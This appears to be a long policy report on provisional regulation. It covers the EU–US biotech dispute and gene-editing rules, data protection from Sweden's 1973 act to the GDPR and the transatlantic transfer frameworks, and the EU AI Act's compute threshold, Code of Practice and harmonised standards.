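The Community had ended its moratorium on approvals before it lost the case. It adopted new laws on labelling and traceability in 2003 and approved a modified sweetcorn in May 2004.

The Community did not appeal and agreed to comply within a year, a deadline the parties then extended. By June 2008 Austria had lifted its ban on importing and processing modified maize (WTO, 2008), but Austrian farmers still could not grow MON 810. Argentina and Canada eventually settled. The United States requested permission to retaliate in January 2008 but soon agreed with the Community to suspend the arbitration. The US case is formally still open, and the EU was still presenting status reports on it in April 2026, according to *EU STATEMENTS AS DELIVERED AT THE REGULAR DSB MEETING* (2026) from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service.

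The larger change came in 2015, when the EU let member states ban cultivation of an approved crop for reasons such as land use or farm policy. They no longer had to claim that the crop was dangerous. Austria and more than a dozen other states used this option against MON 810. The panel had made such bans easier to defend by reasoning that if a government imposes one requirement for two independent purposes, the SPS Agreement governs the requirement only so far as it serves health. Other WTO agreements, which do not require a risk assessment, govern the rest.

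The ruling therefore helped American grain exporters more than it helped anyone who wanted to sell seed to European farmers. Several governments replaced provisional bans with lasting ones, which they could defend with much less evidence.

### Gene editing and the American rule of 2020

Gene editing has since complicated both systems. Tools such as CRISPR let breeders change a plant's own DNA at a chosen place, sometimes without leaving any DNA from another species. The result can be identical to a mutation that could arise naturally or through ordinary breeding, which makes it hard to explain why the technique should matter.

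In May 2020 USDA replaced its old regulations with the SECURE rule, which exempted certain plants that breeders could have produced conventionally. Developers could decide for themselves whether an exemption applied or ask APHIS for confirmation. Other plants went through a review of whether they posed a plausible plant pest risk. USDA said reviews under the new process took about 41 days on average. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, objected that most engineered and edited plants would now escape oversight.

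A federal court in California vacated the rule on 2 December 2024. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the judge found that APHIS acted arbitrarily when it left out its separate power over noxious weeds and when it adopted the conventional-breeding exemptions. The judge rejected the argument that APHIS had unlawfully handed its authority to private companies. The ruling applied only to the future, so decisions USDA had already issued remained valid, as APHIS (2024) told developers the same week.

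APHIS went back to its regulations as they stood in 2019, including the test of whether a developer used material from a plant pest. In May 2026 it asked the public how to replace them. According to Mondaq's *USDA RFI Seeks Input on Regulatory Considerations*, APHIS acknowledged that the old regulations take little account of advances since the late 1980s and said it had found no distinct set of risks in engineered plants.

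USDA has also planned an interim final rule, "Regaining Lost Efficiencies for Products of Biotechnology", which could exempt some low-risk plants, but it had not published the text as of March 2026. *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that in November APHIS announced it had received another petition to deregulate a modified maize. The old procedure was therefore still in use almost two years after the court revived it.

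### The European regulation of 2026

Europe started with stricter rules. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that organisms made with new mutagenesis techniques, including gene editing, fall under the legislation on genetically modified organisms. A breeder who made one small edit in wheat therefore needed the same kind of authorisation as a company that had added a bacterial gene.

The Commission proposed a change in 2023, and the European Parliament and the Council adopted Regulation 2026/1388 on 17 June 2026. It covers plants from targeted mutagenesis, which alters existing DNA, and cisgenesis, which inserts genes from the same species or one it can cross with. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) announced the vote. The regulation divides the plants into two categories:

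| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which plants | Those with a limited number and type of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced | Those with more extensive or complex changes |
| What the developer must do | Have the plant's status verified | Obtain a risk assessment and authorisation |
| Treatment afterwards | As a conventional plant | As a genetically modified organism, with labelling |

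At Parliament's request, plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides cannot qualify for category 1. Maize edited to have the traits of T25 or MON 810 would therefore still need full authorisation, however small the edit.

Europe has moved towards judging the finished plant, while the United States has, for now, returned to a test that depends partly on how the developer made it. The European category 1 looks much like the American exemption of 2020, though the comparison with conventional breeding is an obvious one for regulators.

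Neither reform has settled the matter internationally. The Cartagena Protocol covers organisms with a "novel combination of genetic material" from modern biotechnology, and governments can reasonably disagree about whether one small edit creates such a combination. A plant that the EU treats as conventional may still need consent as a modified organism in a country that imports its seed.

The EU regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission. Before then, the Commission has to adopt further rules on what developers must submit and how authorities will verify category 1 plants. It gathered comments on these rules in September. Until July 2028, existing legislation on genetically modified organisms applies to every edited plant the new regulation covers.

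## Data protection: from Sweden's 1973 law to the GDPR and transatlantic transfers

Several European governments regulated computer records in the 1970s, before any international agreement on personal data existed. Later international rules kept most of the principles of these national laws but dropped Sweden's requirement to get permission in advance for computer files. The United States has never had a general data protection law, but since 2000 a series of stopgap arrangements has let companies send European data there.

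### Hesse and Sweden

The German state of Hesse passed the first data protection law in October 1970, while it was moving its administrative records to central computers. The law covered only public bodies and required them to protect records from unauthorised access. It also gave individuals a right to have errors corrected and created a commissioner whom no minister could instruct.

Sweden passed the first national data protection law in May 1973. According to the historian Lars Ilshammar, Swedes saw the computer as a harmless engineering tool in the early 1960s, but as a symbol of large-scale technological society a few years later. The debate about computers peaked over the 1970 census, and by then it was mostly about privacy.

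Neither law was explicitly provisional. But according to Erika von Brunken, it soon became obvious that the Swedish law needed amending, and in May 1976 the government set up a commission to review it.

At first, anyone in Sweden who wanted to keep computer records about people needed special authorisation from a new agency, the Data Inspection Board. The version of *The Data Act 1973* (1973) that applied from 1989 instead required almost everyone who kept such records to hold a licence, and to get separate permission for riskier files. A mail-order company could record its customers under its licence, but it needed permission to add people who had never bought anything from it. It also needed permission, and special reasons, to record anyone's health, race, religion or political views. The reasons for recording criminal convictions had to be "specially cogent", unless the applicant was an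 authority with a legal duty to keep such records.

The board granted permission if it saw no reason to expect an "undue encroachment" on privacy. It then wrote rules for each file, which could cover the equipment, who could receive the data and when the keeper had to delete it. Its inspectors could enter any premises where someone processed personal data by computer. A person who kept a file without the necessary licence or permission risked up to a year in prison and the loss of the file.

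Other parts of the act did not depend on anyone's permission. The keeper of a file had to have a specific purpose for it, record only what fit that purpose, protect the data and correct mistakes. Once every twelve months, anyone could ask in writing what a file held about them and receive an answer, usually for free.

The board had less control over the state than over companies. Files that the government or parliament decided to create needed no permission, although the board had to give its opinion first. Companies could appeal the board's decisions to the government, so the board was not fully independent.

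### Why Sweden gave up advance permission

Sweden dropped the requirement because it became too time-consuming as computers spread, according to *Swedish Attempts to Regulate the Internet*. The act also defined a computer file so broadly that it covered any mention of a person in ordinary text. This hardly mattered when computers were large machines owned by government offices or big companies, but once people used the internet at home, almost everything they did online was illegal under the act.

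A case from 1978 had already shown that a restriction that made sense for a list of party members could also restrict conversation. The act led to a ban on Sweden's first bulletin board system, which let people leave messages for one another on a shared computer. *Freedom of Speech, The EU Data Protection Directive* recounts that the system could reopen half a year later, provided its users did not discuss sensitive subjects such as politics and religion.

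Permits became impractical as computers spread, because the board had to review more applications as the number of files grew. The duties to have a purpose for a file and to correct errors in it remained practical because they fall on whoever keeps the file. This is probably a better explanation than any change of view about privacy for why the principles outlasted the permits.

European law then determined what replaced the permits. Öman (2004), in *Implementing Data Protection in Law*, writes that Sweden asked a committee to revise the 1973 act completely before the EU formally adopted its data protection directive in October 1995. The committee reported in 1997, and the *Personal Data Act (1998:204)* (1998) followed the next April. The *Personal Data Ordinance (1998:1191)* (1998) kept the Data Inspection Board as the supervisory authority and listed exceptions to a new duty to notify it.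 Sweden had been relaxing its permits for years, so it would probably have abandoned them without the directive, but perhaps later and with different replacement rules.

### From national laws to international texts

The OECD adopted non-binding privacy guidelines in September 1980. Under their eight principles, an organisation should, among other things, limit what it collects, state its purpose, keep the data secure and let people see what it holds about them. The OECD also wanted to stop governments from using privacy as a reason to obstruct trade, so it asked members not to restrict data flows to other members that substantially follow the guidelines.

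The Council of Europe put similar principles into a treaty, Convention 108, which it opened for signature in January 1981. The Council is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and countries outside Europe can also join the convention. Sweden was the first to ratify it, in 1982, and it took effect in 1985.

The EU's 1995 directive required each member state to put detailed rules into its own law. The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016, and it has applied directly in every member state since May 2018.

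| | Swedish act (1989 version) | OECD Guidelines (1980) | Convention 108 (1981) | EU directive (1995) | GDPR (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Required | Recommended | Required | Required | Required |
| Access for the individual | Required, usually free once a year | Recommended | Required | Required | Required, normally free |
| Permission in advance | Licence, plus permission for riskier files | None | None | Notice to the authority, which checks risky uses first | No general notice; consultation if a high risk remains |
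| Supervisory authority | Data Inspection Board | None required | Contact authority only; a 2001 protocol added supervision | Required, and independent | Required, independent and able to fine |
| Sending data abroad | Board's permission, except to Convention 108 states | Free flow to members that substantially comply | Free flow between parties, with exceptions | Free within the EU; elsewhere, adequate protection or an exception | As in the directive, in more detail |

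The principles that the later international texts share with Sweden's act probably came from several early laws and reports, not from Sweden alone. An American government committee published a very similar list of principles in July 1973, two months after Sweden passed its act, and the United States took part in the OECD talks.

The spread of the independent authority is easier to trace because the OECD and the Council of Europe initially left it out of their standards. Laws in Hesse, Sweden, France and elsewhere kept it, and the 1995 directive brought it into EU law. The directive required more independence than the Swedish board had under the 1989 act, and on this point it is closer to Hesse's law than to Sweden's.

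The EU eventually dropped notification for much the same reason that Sweden had dropped permits. Authorities could do little with most of the forms that companies sent them. Under the GDPR, a company instead keeps its own record of what it does with personal data and shows it to the authority on request. In 1989 the Swedish act similarly required keepers to list their files, the purposes of those files and the extent to which data from them went abroad. Such lists are too ordinary for the similarity to be evidence that the Swedish act influenced the GDPR.

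The Swedish act and Convention 108 also affected each other. Under the 1989 version of the act, a company needed the board's permission if it expected someone to process its data abroad, unless the processing would take place solely in a country that had joined the convention. This early equivalence clause rewarded other countries for joining, because their firms could then receive Swedish data without the board's permission.

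### National authorities and the 1995 directive

The European Commission was slow to propose a law of its own. In 1981 it only recommended that member states ratify Convention 108. When it proposed a directive in 1990, seven of the twelve member states had data protection laws. The exceptions were Belgium, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain.

That gap gave some national authorities considerable power. In 1989, the French authority allowed Fiat to send staff records from France to Italy only after the Italian parent company promised by contract to apply French standards. If authorities had routinely imposed such conditions, companies would have struggled to run one personnel department for several countries, just as the Community was trying to complete its single market.

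The political scientist Abraham Newman thinks the authorities used this power deliberately. *Building Transnational Civil Liberties* (Newman 2008) compares the history of the directive with two standard theories of European integration. In the first, governments bargain according to their national interests, especially economic ones. In the second, integration in one area creates pressure to integrate the next, which European institutions use. Newman argues that both theories leave out the national officials who promoted the directive. These officials had expertise, legal powers and contacts in other countries. They threatened to block data flows within Europe unless the Community adopted common protection, and overcame opposition from large firms and some governments.

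The directive fits this account. It gave the authorities a permanent working party to advise the Commission, and required countries without an authority to create one. But in exchange for a common minimum standard, national authorities lost the power to block transfers to other member states on privacy grounds. Export controls now applied to transfers out of the EU.

Newman's book draws on archives and many interviews with politicians, civil servants, companies and campaigners. People who worked for a data protection authority may well remember its role as larger than it was. The threat to block data would also have had little force without the single market, which the authorities did not create. The second standard theory therefore explains more than Newman's argument might suggest, though it does not explain why the directive was so strict.

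Another explanation is that the EU's market is large enough to put pressure on foreign firms and their governments to adopt its rules. The EU's rule on data exports adds to this pressure, since data can flow freely to a country only if the Commission finds its protection adequate. Japan, for instance, added special rules for data from the EU before the Commission accepted its law in 2019. Schwartz (2013) attributes part of the EU's international role in privacy to the power of its member states to block transfers to other countries, including the United States.

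Market size cannot fully explain why the EU's strict rules spread, because the American market was large too. Yet far more countries adopted the EU's rules than the self-regulation that the United States promoted, according to the publisher's description of Newman's *Protectors of Privacy*. Market size also does not explain why the EU had strict rules in the first place. Newman's account best explains the directive's origin, and market size best explains its spread beyond Europe. Another, simpler reason for the spread is that the directive and the GDPR were complete texts that a ministry could adapt, whereas American privacy law was scattered across many statutes.

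### What the number of privacy laws shows

Recent counts of countries with a general data protection law range from about 140 to 170. The totals differ because some include separate jurisdictions such as Hong Kong, or laws that have passed but not yet taken effect. By any of these counts, most countries now have such a law, and many of the laws use European concepts.

The lists do not show whether anyone enforces the laws. A list that counts statutes would have included South Africa from 2013, when it passed its act, but most of the act took effect only in 2020, and organisations then had another year to comply. Most lists also count China's 2021 law, which has purpose limits and rights of access similar to those in European law. However, the main regulator is a government body, and Chinese citizens cannot take complaints about state surveillance to an independent authority.

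Enforcement is uneven inside the EU too. In June 2013, Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish data protection authority about Facebook's transfers of data to the United States. In May 2023 the authority fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion and ordered it to suspend the transfers. The case took almost ten years and two rulings by the EU's highest court, even though Ireland has an independent regulator and one of the world's strictest privacy laws.

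A better measure would count investigations, fines companies actually paid and cases against the government, along with the authority's staff. These figures are harder to collect, and a low number of fines can mean either that a regulator is weak or that companies obey the law.

### American sectoral law and Safe Harbor

The United States passed one of its first privacy laws, on credit reports, in the same month that Hesse passed its law. It then legislated sector by sector, with separate federal laws for areas such as medical records, video rentals and children's data. Congress considered general privacy bills in 2022 and 2024, but neither passed. For companies that the sector-specific laws don't cover, the main federal safeguard is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency, which can act against unfair or deceptive practices.

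Since the 1995 directive took effect, the EU has prohibited most exports of personal data to countries without adequate protection, so that companies cannot avoid its rules by sending the data abroad. It makes exceptions for necessary transfers, such as sending a traveller's details to an American hotel to book a room, but these do not cover a European company that moves all its records to an American data centre.

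In July 2000 the Commission accepted an arrangement called Safe Harbor. An American company could publicly promise to follow a set of privacy principles and certify this each year to the Department of Commerce. If it broke the promise, the FTC could treat that as deception. The Commission regarded participating companies' protection as adequate, although American law had not changed. The decision provided for an evaluation after three years but had no expiry date. More than 4,000 companies were using Safe Harbor when it ended fifteen years later.

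### Why the court annulled the first two arrangements

Schrems made his complaint in 2013 after Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, revealed how much data American intelligence agencies collected from internet companies. The Irish authority declined to investigate because the Commission had already decided that Safe Harbor was adequate. An Irish court referred the matter to the EU's Court of Justice.

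In October 2015, in *Schrems I*, the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's decision on Safe Harbor. The Safe Harbor principles bound companies but not the American government, and American national security requirements took precedence over them. The Commission had not established that American law limited surveillance of the transferred data or that Europeans had any legal remedy against it. The court said a foreign country's protection had to be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, though its methods could differ. It also ruled that national data protection authorities must investigate complaints about data transfers even when the Commission has approved the transfers.

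The court found fault with the powers of American intelligence agencies, which no promise by a company could limit. It did not examine whether the privacy principles themselves were good enough.

The Commission approved a replacement, the Privacy Shield, in July 2016. Its main addition was an ombudsperson in the State Department who would handle Europeans' complaints about surveillance. Schrems returned to court, and in July 2020 the Court of Justice annulled this decision too, in *Schrems II*. The court found that American surveillance law did not restrict collection to what was strictly necessary and gave Europeans no rights they could enforce against the authorities in court. The ombudsperson was part of the executive and could not issue binding orders to the intelligence agencies.

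For three years after the second ruling there was no general arrangement, but data continued to cross the Atlantic. Most companies relied on standard contractual clauses, which the Commission had drafted for exporters and importers to sign. The court had left these clauses valid, on condition that the exporter check whether the law of the receiving country would let the importer comply with them. In the United States that was often doubtful, for the same reasons that the court had struck down the Privacy Shield. Meta used such clauses for the transfers that led to its fine in 2023.

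### The Data Privacy Framework and the Latombe case

The current arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, dates from July 2023. More than 3,700 organisations had joined it by November 2026, according to Duball's *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (2026). Companies still certify themselves. A European with a complaint goes first to the company, then to an independent complaints body and, if necessary, to binding arbitration, and few cases should reach the FTC.

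The larger change concerns surveillance. In October 2022, President Biden signed an executive order telling intelligence agencies to collect data only where necessary and proportionate, terms that European lawyers use. His administration also set up a Data Protection Review Court within the Department of Justice to issue binding decisions on complaints from Europeans.

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework. He also sits on the board of the French data protection authority but brought the case in his personal capacity (Allioui, 2025, *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*). He argued that the review court was not independent and that American agencies could collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. The General Court dismissed the case on 3 September 2025. It accepted the rules that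 protect the review court's judges from dismissal without cause, and held that judicial review after bulk collection could be sufficient.

Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025, asking the Court of Justice to set the judgment aside and annul the framework (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe*, 2025). Soon afterwards, Nash (2025) warned in *The European Commission’s Rejection of Latombe* that the framework remained politically fragile and vulnerable to shifts in Washington. The Court had still not ruled in late November 2026.

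On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the US Supreme Court upheld the president's removal of an FTC commissioner without cause. EU treaty law requires an independent authority to oversee data protection, and the Commission's decision allowing data transfers to the US relies on the FTC's independence. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, an article by noyb, the campaign group Schrems founded, counts 259 references to the FTC's role in that decision. It also points out that the review court's independence rests on an executive order, which the president can change at any time. In July, the European Data Protection Board, which represents the EU's national authorities, asked the Commission to review the framework.

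American and European officials have defended the framework. Duball reports that Alex Greenstein, who directs it at the Department of Commerce, said the FTC could still enforce companies' promises. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said the American ruling mainly concerned the framework's commercial side, not government access to data.

Klingvall's distinction is correct but incomplete, since the EU's requirement of independent oversight also covers commercial processing. It is harder to say whether the FTC's new position makes American protection less than "essentially equivalent", because the Court of Justice has not required foreign regulators to be organised exactly like European ones. Counting references to the FTC does not settle this. The argument about the review court looks like a greater threat to the framework, since the Court of Justice annulled the Privacy Shield partly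 because its ombudsperson lacked independence from the executive.

Latombe's case may not resolve any of this, because in an action for annulment EU judges normally assess a decision on the facts at the time of its adoption, here July 2023. In *Schrems I*, which reached the Court of Justice through a national court, the judges also considered later events. Schrems is preparing a new challenge based on the *Slaughter* ruling, but had not filed it by 19 November 2026. The Court could therefore reject Latombe's appeal and still invalidate the framework in a later case.

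### How a bridge lasts without common rules

Safe Harbor, the Privacy Shield and the Data Privacy Framework have covered transatlantic transfers for almost 23 of the 26 years since July 2000. In that time the EU replaced its directive with a stricter regulation, while Congress passed no general privacy law. The arrangements lasted because they required little of either side's legislature. When the Court of Justice annulled one, the Commission and the American government had strong commercial reasons to negotiate another. They could also reuse most of the old text, and noyb calls the current framework largely a copy of its predecessors.

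The three transatlantic transfer arrangements have had limited effect on American law. The 2022 executive order limits surveillance in terms the Court of Justice had used, and it would be hard to explain without the two *Schrems* rulings. But it concerns intelligence agencies, and a later president can revoke it. None of the arrangements gave Americans new rights when they shop at American websites.

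Transatlantic transfer arrangements such as Safe Harbor may have delayed a US federal privacy law, because companies that can certify themselves have less need of one, but the evidence is thin. Many large American companies have asked Congress for a general law, partly to replace differing state laws. The bills failed over disputes about whether to replace those laws and about individuals' right to sue. Those disputes would have existed without Safe Harbor.

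### Proposals to loosen the GDPR

The Commission now wants to relax parts of the GDPR. In November 2025 it proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, which Commissioner Henna Virkkunen presented as a way to remove "regulatory clutter", according to IAPP's *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act*.

The most important amendment concerned the definition of personal data. Suppose a hospital replaces its patients' names with codes, keeps the key and sends the coded records to a software company. Under the proposal, the hospital's ability to identify the patients would not by itself make the records personal data for the company. If the records were not personal data for the company, the GDPR would not apply to what it did with them. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said this "would significantly narrow the concept of personal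 data", as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

Member states rejected the new definition. Their October 2026 position, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), keeps the existing definition and adds standards for replacing names with codes. They did accept other changes. Some sensitive data could be used, with safeguards, to train AI models and verify people's identity biometrically, and websites would need fewer consent banners for cookies.

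The campaign group EDRi objects to the whole Digital Omnibus. Its *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) calls the package deregulation presented as simplification and says the evidence for it is weak. Some of the changes, such as fewer cookie banners, could still save people a lot of clicking with little loss of privacy. The attempt to change the definition of personal data was more serious because every duty in the GDPR depends on that definition.

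The European Data Protection Board and Wiewiórowski had jointly opposed the new definition, and their opinion supported the governments' case. Thirty years after national authorities pressed for the directive, their successors were helping to defend the core of the law that replaced it. The early laws, unlike a set of principles with no authority to enforce it, had created institutions that would later defend data protection law.

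The GDPR amendments cannot become law until the European Parliament agrees on a position and negotiates with the member states' governments. In December 2026 the business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that talks in Parliament had paused because the largest group, the centre-right European People's Party, was divided.

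## The European Union's AI Act and the technical standards written under it

The Digital Omnibus of November 2025 also contained a bill on artificial intelligence, which moved much faster than the GDPR amendments and became law in July 2026. It postponed a large part of the EU's AI Act, the first comprehensive AI law in any large economy, mainly because the technical standards meant to show companies how to comply were not ready.

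The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Legislators put provisional rules in it, although they did not call the whole law provisional. These rules include a computing threshold they described as "initial" and a code of practice that developers can use until there is a standard.

### Duties for general-purpose models

Most of the Act regulates AI systems according to their intended use. It bans a few uses and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. A general-purpose model, like the ones behind chatbots, can be used for almost anything. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on such models, but Parliament and the member states added one during the negotiations.

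*Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities and give usable information to companies that build on the model. Providers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers that release a model openly are exempt from the documentation duties, unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

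A model belongs in that group if its capabilities have a high impact, which *Article 51* presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A common approximation for the computation used in training is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. The legal total can be higher, because *Recital 111* also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data before release.

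Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents to the Commission and protect their models against theft and misuse, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). A provider can argue that a model above the computation threshold is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below it as having systemic risk.

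### A threshold that was meant to move

The recital calls for officials to adjust the threshold over time, and Article 51 lets the Commission do so by delegated act, which is much simpler than passing a new law. The change takes effect unless Parliament or the member states object within three months, a period either can extend by another three.

The Commission had nonetheless left the figure unchanged when it consolidated the Act in July 2026. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that, a year earlier, France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to spare local firms, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had supported a revision. In October 2025, the Commission's own research centre published six reports on the model rules, which covered the computing thresholds among other subjects (MLex, 2025,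 *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*). Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, by April 2026, tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months and the Commission had still not committed to an update.

It is unclear whether the threshold should rise or fall. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which supports the French and German position that the threshold should rise as those models improve. But a model that could help someone make a weapon does not become safer because a competitor has trained a better one. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same capability with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

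Manufacturers designed drones to fit the 250-gram limit, but hardly anyone has designed a product around the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so if that threshold lasts, it will more likely be because officials cannot agree on a better one.

### The Code of Practice as a bridge

A duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks does not specify which tests a company must run. The EU intended standards to supply this detail, but none existed for general-purpose models when the duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025 after a process with nearly 1,000 participants, fills this gap (the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*).

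The Code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers, and one on safety and security for providers of the most advanced models, as SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explains. Under the safety chapter, a company writes a framework that sets out which risks it will accept, tests the model against it and reports the results to the Commission's AI Office. It must consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and loss of human control over the model.

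Article 53 allows providers to rely on a code "until a harmonised standard is published", so the Code is an interim rule, though a voluntary one. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

A company that signs a code of practice gets less legal protection than one that follows a standard. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, notes that codes do not grant a presumption of conformity. It also removed the Commission's power to approve codes by implementing act. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate, but it could still find that a signatory has broken the law.

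The Code may remain in use for a long time. The Commission's request for standards covers high-risk systems, and the Commission is delaying standards for general-purpose models so that it can test the Code first, according to MLex's *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*. There is a decent case for waiting, since developers still disagree about how to measure the most serious risks, but no scheduled date or expected event will end the Code's interim role.

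### What applies in December 2026

The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. The table shows the Act's original and current dates.

| Duty | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| First set of bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
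| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025; models already on sale have until 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those already on sale |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

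Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties for newer general-purpose models, including through fines. The most powerful models are therefore supervised, while a simple program that ranks job applicants is not supervised under the high-risk rules.

Parliament approved the amendments by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and presented the delay as time to put the necessary standards and support in place (European Parliament, *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026)). The law also attributes the delay partly to member states that were late in setting up authorities to supervise the rules.

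An exemption for older systems will prolong the delay beyond the new dates. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the duties apply, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hiring program that reaches the market in November 2027 could stay outside the rules for years. Most software changes often, which will limit the exemption's effect, but the exemption also gives companies a reason not to improve an old product. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

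### How a European standard is made

EN 18286, the standard on quality management, is the first to have gone through the whole process. Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data and incidents. EN 18286 turns this into requirements that a company can follow and an auditor can check. "Quality" in this standard means compliance with the law, as Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, whereas in ISO 9001, the general standard that German operators of driverless vehicles have to follow for their documents, it mostly concerns customer satisfaction.

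The process began in 2023, before the Act was law, when the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI. The Commission later amended the request to fit the Act's final text. CEN and CENELEC are private associations of national standards bodies, and CENELEC deals with electrical technology.

JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, drafts the standards. Its experts come from industry, universities and other organisations, and many work for companies that will have to comply with the Act. The committee missed its original deadline of April 2025.

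The draft next goes to public enquiry, in which national bodies collect comments and vote. The draft of EN 18286, labelled prEN 18286, reached this stage in October 2025. That month CEN and CENELEC also adopted emergency measures, which their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes as exceptional and temporary. Under these measures, a small group would finish the six most delayed drafts. If an enquiry went well, members would skip the formal vote that normally follows, and the committee would deal with the comments in the next version.

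CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026. Their members must then give it the status of a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standard.

At this point a company could buy EN 18286 and follow it, but would gain no legal advantage until the Commission had assessed the standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, which it did on 14 October 2026 (Digital Policy Alert). A company that follows a cited standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A company can comply in some other way, but then it has to prove that it meets those requirements.

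EN 18286 changes little for now, because the duty it helps companies meet will not apply before December 2027, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that the standard "changes everything". The arguably more important standard on risk management reached public enquiry only in May 2026, according to the cover of the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

Critics also object to who writes the standards. The University of Turku's article mentions complaints that the process is opaque and open to capture by well-resourced technology companies, and the European Ombudsman has questioned the Commission about its transparency and inclusiveness. Some outsiders do take part, including the consumer organisation ANEC, which contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). But a group with two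 experts benefits less from a committee seat than a company that can send someone to every meeting, and the emergency measures made missing a meeting a greater disadvantage.

### The fallback the Commission has not used

Under Article 41, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself in place of standards, but only if it has requested a standard and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline or delivered something inadequate. It cannot do so if it expects to cite a suitable standard within a reasonable period.

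A provider that follows the specifications gets the same presumption of conformity. Once the Commission cites a standard on the same requirements, it must repeal the specifications. This is a firmer commitment than the German transport ministry gave for its driverless-vehicle ordinance, because the law defines the event that ends the interim rule. The Commission still has some control over the timing, since it decides whether to cite the standard.

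In 2026 legislators instead postponed the high-risk duties, citing the late arrival of common specifications among their reasons. The Commission would also have needed time to write them. For general-purpose models, the Commission can't use common specifications as a fallback until it has requested a standard.

### European and ISO texts

A European standard can become an international one, and international standards often become European ones. CEN has had the Vienna Agreement with ISO since 1991. CENELEC has a similar agreement, the Frankfurt Agreement of 2016, with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes AI standards jointly with ISO. Each agreement lets one organisation lead the drafting of a text and both vote on it in parallel.

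When CEN votes to adopt an ISO standard, all its members, in more than thirty countries, must adopt it too. But a standards body in Brazil or Japan can ignore a European text even after ISO votes to adopt it.

So far, AI standards have mostly passed from the international bodies to Europe. JTC 21 has adopted ISO and IEC texts on terminology and machine learning, and Smith mentions a joint draft, numbered 24970, on the records that AI systems keep of their own operation. For quality management, the committee wrote what Smith calls a "home-grown" text instead of starting from ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on managing AI. That standard lets an organisation set its own objectives and manage risks to them, while the Act is about risks to other people's health, safety and rights.

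This makes EN 18286 fit the Act better but makes it less suitable for adoption as an international standard, because ISO would have to remove the references to EU law and the standard would lose much of its purpose. European ideas are more likely to spread through joint drafts such as 24970, because negotiators from elsewhere vote on the same text. Those negotiators can also add their own ideas, so a European requirement that appears in a joint draft may not have started in Europe.

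### South Korea and Japan

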